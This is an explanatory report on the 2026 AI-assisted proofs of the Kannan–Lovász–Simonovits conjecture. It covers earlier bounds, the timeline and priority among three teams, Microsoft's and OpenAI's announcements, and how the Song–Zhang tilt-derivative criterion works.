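# How mathematicians and the press received Microsoft's AI-assisted proof of the KLS conjecture

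## What does the KLS conjecture say, and what was known before October 2026?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture is about cutting convex shapes in spaces of many dimensions. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits posed it in 1995 while working on algorithms that estimate the volume of such shapes. The best cut divides a shape in two through the least surface, relative to the size of the smaller part. The conjecture is that the best flat cut is at most a fixed number of times worse than the best cut of any kind, flat or curved, and that this number is the same in every dimension. It remained open until October 2026, when Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang proved it, with the help of AI agents, in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (2026).

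### Convex bodies and how to measure a bottleneck

A convex body is a solid region that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Balls, cubes and simplices, which generalize the triangle and tetrahedron to n dimensions, are all convex, but a dumbbell is not. Lee and Vempala (2018), in the survey *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture*, use the dumbbell to illustrate bad isoperimetry. It has two heavy lumps joined by a neck, and the thinner the neck, the less surface a cut needs to separate the lumps. A convex body cannot have this shape, but it is much harder to see how close it can come when n is large.

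Specialists usually work with log-concave measures, a somewhat larger class that includes the uniform distribution on any convex body. A log-concave measure is a probability distribution with density e^(−V), where V is a convex function that may take the value infinity. For the uniform distribution on a convex body, V is constant inside the body and infinite outside. Every Gaussian is also log-concave. The larger class is convenient because projecting a log-concave measure onto fewer dimensions gives another log-concave measure, whereas projecting a uniform distribution may not give a uniform one. For example, projecting the uniform distribution on a triangle onto one of its sides gives a distribution that thins out towards the ends.

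Stretching a body makes it easier to cut, since a long needle has a tiny cross-section. A fair comparison between bodies therefore needs a standard position. A body or measure is isotropic if its centre of gravity is at the origin and its variance is 1 in every direction. A shift and a linear stretch bring any convex body with a non-empty interior into this position.

The last definition is the Poincaré constant, C_P. For a function f and a random point X from the measure, C_P is the smallest number C for which

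Var f(X) ≤ C · E|∇f(X)|²

holds whatever f is. The left side is how much f varies over the whole body, and the right side is its average squared steepness. On a dumbbell, let f be 0 on one lump and 1 on the other, and let it climb only inside the neck. The variance is about 1/4, while the gradient is zero except in a region with hardly any mass, so C must be huge. A large Poincaré constant is the mark of a bottleneck.

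For an isotropic measure, C_P is at least 1, because a linear function with slope 1 has variance 1 and squared gradient 1. The KLS conjecture is that C_P is also at most some universal constant, which means that linear functions are the worst case up to a fixed factor.

### One conjecture in three forms

*Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) gives three equivalent versions of the conjecture for a random point X in an isotropic convex body K. Here c and C are positive constants that do not depend on the body or the dimension.

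- Concentration: if f has average zero and never changes by more than the distance moved, then the probability that |f(X)| is at least t is at most 2e^(−ct), for every t > 0.
- Poincaré inequality: Var f(X) ≤ C · E|∇f(X)|² for every smooth f.
- Isoperimetry: any surface that divides K into two parts has (n−1)-dimensional area at least c times the volume of the smaller part.

Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits first stated the conjecture as a problem about cutting a convex body in two, in *Isoperimetric Problems for Convex Bodies and a Localization Lemma* (1995). They conjectured that the smallest possible ratio of the cut's area to the volume of the smaller piece is 1/√α up to a constant factor, where α is the body's largest variance in any direction. They proved the easier half by showing that a plane through the centre of gravity achieves a ratio of this order, which left the harder task of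 proving that no curved surface does much better.

The three forms are equivalent for log-concave distributions, but not for arbitrary ones. Jeff Cheeger showed in 1970 that good isoperimetry always implies a good Poincaré inequality. A Poincaré inequality, in turn, always implies exponential concentration. Peter Buser, and later Michel Ledoux, proved the converse of Cheeger's result for log-concave measures. Emanuel Milman then showed that, for these measures, bounding the variance of functions with slope at most 1 is enough to establish a Poincaré inequality, and concentration gives that bound. Proving any one version of the conjecture therefore proves all three, though the constants may change.

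### The cube as an example

A uniform random number from an interval of length L has variance L²/12, so the isotropic cube has side √12, about 3.46. The Poincaré constant of the interval is L²/π², which is 12/π², about 1.22, when L = √12.

When the coordinates are independent, as they are for a cube, the Poincaré constant of the whole is the largest of the constants of the individual coordinates. Klartag and Lehec (2024) set this fact as an exercise in their lecture notes, *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*. The isotropic cube therefore has a C_P of about 1.22 in every dimension.

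Lawrence Payne and Hans Weinberger proved in 1960 that C_P is at most the squared diameter divided by π², for every convex body. No better bound is possible from the diameter alone. But the long diagonal of the isotropic cube has length √(12n), so their bound is 12n/π², or about 1,216 when n is 1,000, which is a thousand times too large. This happens because the diameter is the distance between opposite corners, which lie very far out and hold almost none of the volume. The squared diameter of the isotropic simplex is even larger, of order n². The KLS conjecture replaces the diameter with the covariance, which depends on where the mass is, so remote corners barely affect it.

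### Thirty years of upper bounds

Papers on the subject state their bounds in terms of two different numbers, C_P and the KLS constant ψ_n, which causes some confusion. The KLS constant comes from the isoperimetric form. For a single measure, ψ is the reciprocal of the smallest ratio of cut surface to the volume of the smaller part, and ψ_n is the largest value of ψ over all isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n. The best cut of the isotropic cube goes straight through the middle, with ratio 2/√12, so the cube's ψ is √3, about 1.73.

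Doubling the size of a body doubles ψ but quadruples C_P, so C_P is naturally compared with ψ². *The KLS Constant Is O(log^{1/4} n)* (Letwin, July 2026) states that the ratio ψ²/C_P always lies between 1/4 and π for log-concave measures. (For the cube it is 3/1.22, or about 2.5.) Squaring a bound on ψ_n therefore gives a bound on C_P, up to a constant factor. The fourth root of log n in Letwin's title becomes a square root of log n for the Poincaré constant.

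Older papers, including the one by Kannan and his co-authors and Lee and Vempala's survey, use ψ for the ratio itself rather than its reciprocal, so a lower bound in those papers corresponds to an upper bound in this report.

| Year | Who | Bound on ψ_n | Bound on C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan and colleagues | √n | n |
| 2007–2011 | Bobkov; Guédon and Milman | n^(5/12) | n^(5/6) |
| 2012 | Eldan, with Guédon and Milman's estimate | n^(1/3) · √log n | n^(2/3) · log n |
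| 2016 | Lee and Vempala | n^(1/4) | √n |
| 2020 | Chen | below every power of n | below every power of n |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | (log n)^5 | (log n)^10 |
| 2022 | Jambulapati and colleagues | (log n)^3.23 | (log n)^6.45 |
| 2023 | Klartag | √log n | log n |
| July 2026 | Letwin | (log n)^(1/4) | √log n |

All entries leave out constant factors. Most of the dates and exponents come from the history in Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*.

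Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved the 1995 bound using a localization lemma. They repeatedly cut space in half, keeping certain integrals positive each time, until only a thin needle remained. This reduced an inequality in n dimensions to one on a line. The bound is weak because some needles may be very long, and a long needle can be split into two large parts across a small boundary.

Eldan (2012), in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog*, replaced the halving with a random process called stochastic localization, which multiplies the density, a little at a time, by random linear factors. A Gaussian factor gradually builds up, and mathematicians already knew that a log-concave measure with a strong Gaussian factor has good isoperimetry. The random changes balance out, so a set that starts with half the mass still has half on average at any later time. However, the covariance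 may become very large in some direction before the Gaussian factor is strong enough to help. Lee and Vempala (2016), in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture*, controlled the covariance by tracking the sum of the squares of its eigenvalues, and obtained a bound on C_P of order √n.

That looked like a barrier for a few years, until Chen (2020), in *An Almost Constant Lower Bound of the Isoperimetric Coefficient*, brought the growth below every power of n, even n^0.001. Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec reached a power of log n in 2022. Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala lowered the exponent in *A Slightly Improved Bound for the KLS Constant* (2022), and Klartag, working alone, reached log n in 2023.

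These statements are about very large n and are easy to misread. With all constants set to 1, (log n)^10 drops below √n only when n passes about 10^39. By contrast, Klartag's log n is about 14 at a million dimensions, where √n is 1,000.

Klartag's bound was still the record when the survey *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) appeared in December 2025, and *Randomstrasse101* (2026), a collection of open problems, included KLS in March. Letwin improved the bound in July, starting with a proof of the Poincaré inequality for quadratic functions with the best possible constant, 2. This result limits the third moments of an isotropic log-concave measure, and an earlier inequality of Klartag's then gives a bound of order √log n on C_P. Pierre Bizeul obtained the same kind of third-moment bound by modifying an argument of Yuansi Chen and Klartag.

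At a million dimensions, √log n is only about 3.7, which might be close enough to a constant for practical purposes. But √log n goes to infinity as n grows, and the conjecture is that C_P stays bounded.

Alexander Kolesnikov and Emanuel Milman had already proved the conjecture for the unit balls of the ℓ_p norms and many related bodies. In 2026, Dan Mikulincer and Ilias Zadik proved it for unconditional bodies, which stay the same when any coordinate changes sign.

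### Thin shells and slices

Two other famous conjectures follow from KLS. One, the thin-shell conjecture, is about how far a random point lies from the centre. For isotropic log-concave X, the average of |X|² is n, so we expect |X| to be near √n. The conjecture is that Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn for a universal C, which places most of the mass in a shell of bounded width around the sphere of radius √n.

The KLS conjecture implies the thin-shell bound, as applying the Poincaré inequality to f(x) = |x|² shows. The gradient is 2x, so the average squared gradient is 4n, and Var(|X|²) ≤ 4n · C_P. If C_P is bounded by a constant independent of n, the thin-shell bound follows.

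In 1,000 dimensions, for example, a random point of the isotropic cube lies about 31.6 from the centre, give or take 0.45, although the corners are nearly 55 away. Probabilists care about thin shells because they lead to a central limit theorem for convex bodies. When a body's mass sits in a thin shell, most of its one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian.

In the 1980s, Jean Bourgain posed the slicing problem, which is whether every n-dimensional convex body of volume 1 has a flat slice whose (n−1)-dimensional volume is at least some universal constant. Ronen Eldan and Klartag showed that the answer is yes if the thin-shell conjecture, which follows from KLS, is true.

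Keith Ball and Van Hoang Nguyen found a more direct route from KLS to the slicing conjecture, through entropy. Adding two independent copies of X and dividing by √2 raises the entropy. If the Poincaré constant is bounded, the rise is at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the entropy of X and that of a Gaussian. For log-concave measures the rise is at most a constant times n, so the gap is then also at most a constant times n. This bound on the gap is equivalent to the slicing conjecture.

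The two weaker conjectures, slicing and thin-shell, were proved before KLS. Klartag and Lehec proved slicing by building on an estimate that Qingyang Guan posted in December 2024, and they proved thin-shell in 2025, as they recount in *A note on slicing* (2026). In July 2026 Chen and Klartag found the sharp form of the thin-shell bound, Var(|X|²) ≤ 8n. Eldan had already proved a partial converse in his 2012 paper, showing that a thin-shell bound implies a KLS bound up to logarithmic factors. So by 2025 KLS was known to be true up to logarithmic factors, and only those factors remained to be removed.

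### Random walks and sampling

The conjecture came out of the practical problem of picking a random point from a high-dimensional convex body. One method, the ball walk, starts at a point in the body. At each step it chooses a random point in a small ball around its current position, moves there if that point is inside the body, and otherwise stays put. After enough steps, its position is close to uniformly random. A bottleneck in the body would trap the walk on one side, so the number of steps needed depends on ψ_n.

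If the walk has a "warm" start, from a distribution already fairly close to the target, it needs about n² · ψ_n² steps in an isotropic body, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lee and Vempala's 2016 bound on ψ_n made that n^2.5. KLS reduces it to n², which is the best possible because the cube needs that many steps. KLS doesn't give this improvement from an arbitrary starting point. For that case, Lee and Vempala proved a bound of n^2.5 by another method and showed that their analysis was essentially the best possible, whether or not the conjecture is true.

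Algorithms that estimate volume rely mainly on such random points. Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Kannan published the first polynomial-time algorithm in 1989, and it took about n^23 steps. By 2003 Lovász and Vempala had cut this to n^4, and in 2021 He Jia, Aditi Laddha, Yin Tat Lee and Vempala gave an algorithm that takes n³ · ψ_n² steps.

These counts ignore logarithmic factors, and mathematicians have known since 2022 that ψ_n² is at most a power of log n. Most of the benefit of KLS for algorithms was therefore available four years before the proof, and the remaining question was mainly of interest to geometers.

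### AI agents, Lean and preprints

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and its own intermediate results. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Formalization means writing a theorem and its proof in such a language. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before journal review. Mathematicians usually post preprints on arXiv, a server that keeps every revised version with its date.

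Mathematicians had used language models in this area of geometry before October 2026. Klartag and Lehec describe the sharp thin-shell proof of July 2026 as AI-assisted. Letwin reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro pointed out a special case of the July paper's key theorem. Letwin then noticed that the proof worked for every symmetric matrix. The model also wrote the technical arguments in the appendix.

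## What was posted and announced in October 2026, and who gets the credit?

In September 2026, *A dimension-free bound for the isoperimetric constant of unconditional log-concave measures* (Mikulincer and Zadik, 2026) proved the KLS conjecture for unconditional measures. The best general bound on the Poincaré constant was still √log n. Three teams proved the general case in October. Two of them submitted their proofs on the same evening, less than two hours apart, and one of the two had used the other's main new idea, so credit is harder to assign than Microsoft's announcement suggests.

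### The order of events

The times below are in UTC. For the papers they are the times of submission to arXiv.

- Thursday 1 October, 10:43: Song and Zhang submit version 1 of their paper. Its bound still grows with the dimension.
- Sunday 4 October, 19:30: Bizeul and colleagues submit a proof of the full conjecture.
- Sunday 4 October, 21:21: Song and Zhang submit version 2, which is 140 pages long and also proves the full conjecture.
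- Wednesday 7 October: Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan submit the first version of a third paper.
- Wednesday 21 October, 16:00: Zhang (2026), in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, announces the result on Microsoft Research's blog.

The second of these dates is easy to get wrong for Song and Zhang. Both of their versions share one arXiv page, which gives 1 October as the submission date at the top, next to the title and abstract of version 2. Anyone who copies that date will put their full proof three days too early, and well ahead of the geometers' proof.

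Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan wrote the third paper and revised it twice. The version of 10 November proves that C_P is at most 25 for every isotropic log-concave measure. The first version, dated 7 October, may not have contained the theorem in its current form, though other mathematicians do place the proof in October.

### What version 1 proved

Song and Zhang first called their paper "An O(4^(log* n)) bound for the KLS constant". The iterated logarithm, log* n, is the number of successive logarithms needed to reduce n to 1, so it grows without limit but extremely slowly.

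Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan quote the main result of version 1, its Theorem 7.1, as ψ_n ≤ C · 4^(log*(n+2)). Bizeul and colleagues give the same version's bound as C · 16^(log* n). The two statements agree, although the second looks weaker, because the first bounds the KLS constant and the second bounds the Poincaré constant, which behaves like the square of the KLS constant.

This was a large improvement on √log n, at least for very large n. A bound of this kind eventually drops below the logarithm taken any fixed number of times, such as log log log n. But it still goes to infinity, so version 1 didn't prove the KLS conjecture.

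Version 1, dated 1 October, already contained the Song–Zhang criterion, which turns bounds on high-order derivatives of tilt-averages into a bound on the Poincaré constant. The evidence is a citation by Bizeul and colleagues, who describe the criterion as crucial to their own proof. They cite it as Theorem 5.1 of Song and Zhang's paper and list that paper under its original title.

In version 2, Song and Zhang changed the title to *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, and the paper's source files grew from 42 to 148 kilobytes. The new abstract gives universal bounds on ψ_n and C_P. Darth Sahara (2026) summarized Microsoft's account of the proof in *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии*, a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT. In that account, Song and Zhang applied their recursive method again and showed that the errors at each stage shrink fast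 enough for the total to stay bounded in every dimension.

### Who had the full proof first?

Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec submitted a complete manuscript at 19:30 on 4 October, an hour and 51 minutes before Song and Zhang submitted theirs at 21:21. The submission times are weak evidence about who found a proof first, because a team may spend hours or weeks writing and checking before it submits.

Song and Zhang very probably had their argument before the geometers submitted theirs, because two hours is very little time to find a proof and write a 140-page paper, even with AI agents helping. The geometers could hardly have finished before they saw version 1, since their proof relies on its criterion. If arXiv released version 1 on its usual schedule, it became public on Thursday evening in New York, and the geometers produced their paper in under three days. They could have had longer if Song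 and Zhang had sent them a draft, but there is no sign of that.

arXiv normally holds papers submitted over a weekend until Monday evening, New York time, so neither team is likely to have read the other's full proof there, or taken the last step from it, before submitting its own. The geometers also cite version 1, with its old title and bound, which is consistent with this. This evidence doesn't rule out private contact between the teams.

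The two teams probably did not copy the last step from one another, and the differences between their proofs are better evidence of this than the timing. *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* (2026), a paper from late October on a related problem, briefly compares the two proofs. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec establish bounds that let them apply the Song–Zhang criterion and get a dimension-free result. Song and Zhang instead alternate between estimates of the variance of polynomials and estimates of the spectral gap (the reciprocal of the Poincaré constant), improving each in turn.

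Both teams most likely started from version 1 and closed the remaining gap separately, at nearly the same time. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call the other two proofs "concurrent", which fits the dimension-free results but not the criterion, which was on arXiv several days before any of the full proofs. Neither Song and Zhang nor the three geometers appear to have commented publicly on which team finished first.

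### What Microsoft announced

Microsoft's post came 17 days after the two proofs of 4 October. In its opening paragraphs, Zhang explains the conjecture in terms of flat and curved cuts and writes that two researchers "have proved the KLS conjecture". This is accurate, because version 2 contains a full proof. But the only earlier result those paragraphs mention is the July 2026 bound, so someone who read no further would think that one team had improved the bound from √log n to a constant in one step.

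Judging by Darth Sahara's summary, the rest of the post covers the earlier version with the iterated logarithm, how the pair worked with AI agents, a formalization in Lean 4, and the proofs that other mathematicians produced in parallel. The iXBT item calls those other proofs independent. That is too strong for the proof by Bizeul and colleagues, who finished the argument in their own way but relied on a theorem of Song and Zhang.

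Zhang also says the result removes a major theoretical obstacle to understanding randomized algorithms, but the logarithmic bounds of 2022 had already removed most of it.

### Where the authors work

Xinzhi Zhang, a senior researcher in the Machine Learning and Optimization group at Microsoft Research, submitted both versions of the paper to arXiv. The announcement's opening refers to "two researchers, including Xinzhi Zhang" and gives no affiliation for the other, Zhao Song. Microsoft would presumably have written "two Microsoft researchers" if both worked there, so Song probably works elsewhere.

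Darth Sahara names both authors but describes both as researchers at Microsoft Research. Microsoft's own wording is a better guide, since the company had good reason to claim both authors if it could. "Microsoft's proof" is a convenient label, but only one author is known to work at Microsoft, and the label leaves out the other.

### How mathematicians share out the credit

Bizeul and colleagues share credit with Song and Zhang, though their statement that they provide "the final step in the proof" might sound like a claim to the theorem if read alone. In their abstract they call the Song–Zhang criterion the crucial step, and in the introduction they credit Song and Zhang with several new ideas and the bound of C · 16^(log* n). They also spend a whole section on the proof of the criterion.

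"Final step" was a fair description when the geometers submitted their paper. The only version of Song and Zhang's paper then on arXiv had a bound that depended on the dimension, and the geometers removed that dependence. Two hours later, the phrase was out of date because Song and Zhang had submitted their own final step. Both teams' claims are true, and they conflict only if a reader takes either to mean that no other team completed the final step.

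Some of the credit also belongs to the geometers, two of whom had helped to build the tools for the last stage before Song and Zhang posted anything. The criterion is about exponential tilts, and Bizeul and colleagues trace the use of tilts in the slicing problem to earlier work by Klartag. The three geometers' proof starts from the third-moment bound that Bizeul and Letwin had each derived from Chen and Klartag's work.

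Later papers have generally shared the credit. The late-October paper *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* attributes the theorem jointly to Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec and to Song and Zhang. In November, Li and Zadik (2026) credited all three October papers in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*. They also reinterpreted a slight variant of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof in statistical terms. Zadik had proved the unconditional case with Mikulincer only weeks before.

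Klartag and Lehec, two of the geometers who wrote "final step", also list all three papers in their November note on slicing. In their October paper with Bizeul, they cited Song and Zhang under the title of version 1, but in the note they use the new title, which includes a dimension-free O(1) bound. All of these citations list the teams alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate priority.

This division of credit seems reasonable. Song and Zhang have the clearest claim to the main new idea because they published the criterion before anyone else had a full proof. The theorem has more than one set of authors, and a gap of 111 minutes between submissions is a poor reason to credit only one of them.

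### Did OpenAI also have a proof?

On 6 October, two days after the first full proofs, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. OpenAI attributes the results to an internal frontier model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A proof of KLS would not have been surprising in a collection of that size.

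The closest result seems to concern a related conjecture about log-Sobolev inequalities. A log-Sobolev inequality resembles the Poincaré inequality but bounds a function's entropy instead of its variance. Bizeul had conjectured that a log-concave measure has a log-Sobolev constant of at most a universal constant times K² if its one-dimensional projections have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation K. OpenAI announced a proof of this conjecture, and Li and Zadik, working separately, reached a bound of K² · n^(1/4).

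A log-Sobolev inequality implies a Poincaré inequality, so the result OpenAI announced would give the KLS bound for isotropic measures whose K stays below a fixed number, such as the uniform distribution on a cube. It doesn't cover the general case. For example, the projections of a high-dimensional simplex can have nearly exponential tails, which are much heavier than Gaussian ones, so K grows with the dimension and the bound is no longer dimension-free.

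Li and Zadik count three proofs of the full KLS conjecture, none by OpenAI. They had studied the part of OpenAI's release closest to KLS and would have had good reason to mention a fourth. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 groups of results, including four under metric embeddings and convex geometry and one on sampling from log-concave distributions, but no proof of KLS. The selection omits more than 250 groups, so it can't rule out a proof by itself. Together with Li and Zadik's count, however, it makes an OpenAI proof of KLS in that release very unlikely.

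Such a proof would have made it harder to say who was first. OpenAI released its papers on 6 October, but some of those Fortnow selected are dated 23 September, eight days before Song and Zhang submitted version 1.

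## What is the new idea in Song and Zhang's proof?

Song and Zhang, working with AI agents, found a way to bound the Poincaré constant by pushing the mass of a distribution in one direction and tracking how the averages of functions change. Under their criterion, the distribution has no bottleneck if the high-order derivatives of these averages don't grow too fast. Bizeul and colleagues rewrote the criterion's proof in a single section of their paper, which is the easiest version to follow.

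### Tilts and tilt-averages

Let μ be a probability measure on n-dimensional space and z a vector. The exponential tilt μ_z is the measure whose density relative to μ is

dμ_z/dμ (x) = e^(z·x) / M(z), where M(z) = ∫ e^(z·x) dμ(x).

Dividing by M(z) brings the total mass back to 1. The tilt moves mass in the direction of z, and a longer z moves more of it. A tilt of a log-concave measure is also log-concave, because the tilt only adds a linear term to the convex function V.

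The tilt-average of a function f is its average under the tilted measure, regarded as a function of z:

F_f(z) = ∫ f dμ_z.

At z = 0 this is the ordinary average. If f is 1 on some region and 0 elsewhere, F_f(z) is the share of the mass in that region after the tilt.

For the standard Gaussian on a line, the density is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying by e^(zx) gives the exponent zx − x²/2, which equals −(x − z)²/2 + z²/2. The last term doesn't depend on x, so it disappears when we rescale. Tilting therefore shifts the bell curve by z, giving a Gaussian with mean z and variance 1. For f(x) = x, the tilt-average is F_f(z) = z, whose first derivative is 1 and whose higher derivatives are 0. For f(x) = x², the tilt-average is z² + 1, whose second derivative is 2.

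On a line, F_f has one derivative of each order. In n dimensions, its derivatives of order d form a table with n^d entries, one for each ordered list of d coordinates. Let T_d f be this table at z = 0, divided by d!, and let |T_d f| be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In 1,000 dimensions, T_3 f has a billion entries, so requiring |T_d f| to be small is a strong condition.

### The criterion

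Write ‖f‖ for the square root of the average of f². Bizeul and colleagues state the following consequence of Song and Zhang's Theorem 5.1. Let μ be a log-concave measure that is centred at the origin and has variance at most 1 in every direction. Suppose that some number R ≥ 1 satisfies

|T_d f| ≤ R^d · ‖f‖ for every function f and every d ≥ 1.

Then C_P(μ) ≤ C · R², where C is a universal constant. (The statement also assumes that V is smooth, with curvature between two positive numbers. Every log-concave measure is a limit of such measures, and the bound carries over to the limit.)

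The dimension n can affect these inequalities only through R, so if one value of R works for all isotropic log-concave measures in all dimensions, the KLS conjecture follows.

Mathematicians already had such bounds for the two lowest orders. The entries of T_1 f are the covariances of f with the coordinates, and |T_1 f| is at most ‖f‖ for an isotropic measure. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan derive the bound for d = 2, |T_2 f| ≤ √2 · ‖f‖, from Letwin's July theorem on quadratic functions. The criterion requires similar information about polynomials of every degree.

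Polynomials come in because each entry of T_d f is the average of f multiplied by a polynomial of degree d. On a line, for a measure with mean 0 and variance 1, the first few are

1, x, (x² − 1)/2, (x³ − 3x − E X³)/6.

These are Appell polynomials divided by factorials. Each one after the first is the antiderivative of the one before, with the constant chosen to make the new polynomial's average zero.

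This description gives an easy converse to the criterion. The Poincaré inequality bounds the norm of a mean-zero function by √C_P times the norm of its derivative, so each integration multiplies the norm by at most √C_P. The polynomial x has norm 1, so the polynomial of degree d has norm at most C_P^((d−1)/2), and |T_d f| is at most that number times ‖f‖. The same argument works in n dimensions. Taking R = √C_P is therefore always enough, so the criterion loses only a constant factor, and finding a single R that works in every dimension is equivalent to proving the KLS conjecture.

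Two examples show how closely R² can follow C_P. For the Gaussian, |T_d f| is at most ‖f‖/√(d!), so R = 1 works, and the Poincaré constant is also 1. The second example is the exponential distribution, with density e^(−y) for y > 0, shifted by x = y − 1 so that its mean is 0. The tilt-average of f(x) = x is z/(1 − z) = z + z² + z³ + …, so T_d f = 1 at every order, but for f = e^(0.49y), which has a finite norm, T_d f grows like 1.96^d. The smallest R that works for every f is 2, and R² = 4 is the Poincaré constant of the exponential distribution.

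### How the proof of the criterion works

The proof starts with the function f for which the Poincaré inequality is tightest. This function satisfies Lf = −λf, where L is the operator defined by Lu = Δu − ∇V·∇u and λ is the smallest positive number for which the equation has a nonzero solution. Since λ = 1/C_P, the task is to show that λ can't be too small. The average of f is zero, and if f is scaled so that ‖f‖ = 1, its energy, the average of |∇f|², equals λ.

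The proof builds a sequence of functions, starting with h_1 = f. Subtracting the average of ∇h_1 from ∇h_1 gives a mean-zero field g_1. The next function, h_2, solves −Lh_2 = α_2 · g_1, where the number α_2 is chosen so that ∇h_2 has the same norm as g_1. Repeating these steps with h_2 gives h_3, and so on. Each step takes a gradient, so h_2 has n components, h_3 has n² and h_4 has n³.

Subtracting an average can only lower the energy. If v_i is the energy of h_i, then v_i − v_{i+1} = p_i, where p_i is the squared length of the average of ∇h_i. The energy starts at λ, which gives

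λ = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N + v_{N+1}.

**Using up the energy.** Log-concavity matters mainly at this point. A standard integration by parts, the Bochner identity, gives

‖Lh_i‖² ≥ ‖Lh_{i+1}‖² + χ_i + a · v_i.

Here a > 0 is a lower bound on the curvature of V, and χ_i ≥ 0 is the squared distance between the second derivatives of h_i and α_{i+1}∇h_{i+1}. Adding these inequalities over all i shows that the χ_i and the a · v_i together sum to at most ‖Lf‖² = λ², so the energies v_i tend to zero. Let N be the first index for which v_{N+1} is below λ/2. Then p_1, …, p_N add up to more than λ/2.

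The curvature a could be tiny, which would make N enormous, but neither a nor N appears in the final bound.

**Turning averages into tilt derivatives.** For any suitable function u, the tilt-average of −Lu at z equals the dot product of z with the tilt-average of ∇u. This holds because the tilted measure μ_z has its own operator, L_z u = Lu + z·∇u, and the average of L_z u under μ_z is zero. For the Gaussian with u = x²/2, −Lu = x² − 1 has tilt-average z² and ∇u = x has tilt-average z, so both sides equal z².

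Differentiating this identity once at z = 0 shows that T_1(−Lu) equals the average of ∇u. Applying this to the sequence gives p_i = α_i² · |T_1 g_{i−1}|² for i ≥ 2, where α_i² lies between λ and 2λ for every i up to N. So the lost energy can be written in terms of first-order tilt derivatives.

Repeated differentiation relates the order-d derivatives of g_{i+1} to the order-(d+1) derivatives of g_i, with a factor α_{i+1} of about √λ. Going back d places in the sequence turns order d into order 2d and multiplies the squared size by roughly λ^d. The criterion assumes that the squared size grows by at most a factor of R^(2d) over the same range. If λR² is small, each doubling of the order, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, makes the estimate much smaller.

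**Dealing with asymmetry.** The relation between consecutive orders controls only the average of a table over all rearrangements of its leading indices, and a large table can have a small average because its entries cancel. For example, if a 2-by-2 table has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off it, the average of the table and its index-swapped version is zero.

Bizeul and colleagues handle this with two estimates. The first is that the numbers χ_i, which measure how far the tables g_i are from symmetric, sum to at most λ², so the tables are nearly symmetric. The second is that a table that is symmetric in its first d indices, and separately in its next 2d, is at most 4^d times as large as its average over rearrangements of the first 2d indices. The factor λ^d more than offsets this loss of 4^d.

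**Reaching a contradiction.** Suppose that λR² ≤ 1/(100C²), where C is a constant from the previous steps. Following the doublings through, the sum of the squared first-order derivatives |T_1 g_i|² is at most

4 · (1/100 + 2/100² + 4/100⁴ + …), which is less than 1/20.

The first loss, p_1, is at most λ² ≤ λ/100. The losses then total less than 0.11λ, but they must exceed λ/2. This contradiction shows that λR² > 1/(100C²), so C_P < 100C²R².

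Bizeul and colleagues trace two parts of the argument, the bound on p_1 and the identity for tilt-averages, to Klartag's 2023 paper, and they compare the repeated solving of equations to a construction by Max Fathi. Song and Zhang's advance was to continue past the first step and use derivatives of every order. Bizeul and colleagues also raise the possibility of a very different proof. The bound on T_d f makes F_f an analytic function of complex z in a ball of radius 1/R, so complex analysis might give the criterion directly, but they don't know of such a proof.

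### The recursion

The criterion leaves open how to find R. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec get an R that doesn't depend on n by bounding cumulants, while Song and Zhang use a recursion in which each bound on the Poincaré constant leads to a better one.

Each round needs a source of gain beyond the criterion and its easy converse. With those two alone, a bound on C_P gives R = √C_P, and the criterion then gives C_P ≤ C · C_P, which is no improvement. According to Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, version 1 combined variance estimates for higher-degree polynomials with stochastic localization and a comparison of spectral gaps as the curvature changes. The Gaussian factor that builds up during localization adds curvature, and a measure with curvature at least t has a Poincaré constant of at most 1/t. The difficulty is carrying this information back to the original measure without losing too much.

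These rounds gave the bound C_P ≤ C · 16^(log* n). Bounds of this form typically come from a recursion in which each round replaces a quantity by its logarithm and multiplies the bound by a constant. For example, if B(n) ≤ 16 · B(log n), each use of the inequality takes one more logarithm and adds a factor of 16. After log* n rounds, the quantity inside B is at most 1, and the accumulated factor is 16^(log* n).

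With logarithms to base 2, n = 10^80 reduces as follows:

10^80 → 265.8 → 8.05 → 3.01 → 1.59 → 0.67.

That takes five logarithms, so log* n = 5. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use natural logarithms, for which the answer is 4.

With all constants set to 1 and a dimension of n = 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, version 1's bound is 16^5 = 1,048,576, while Letwin's √log n is about 16. The newer bound is worse there by a factor of more than 60,000.

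| n | log* n | Letwin's bound, √log n | Version 1's bound, 16^(log* n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 5 | 4.5 | 1,048,576 |
| 10^80 | 5 | 16.3 | 1,048,576 |
| 2^65,536 | 5 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 2^(2^48) | 6 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 2^(2^100) | 6 | about 10^15 | 16,777,216 |

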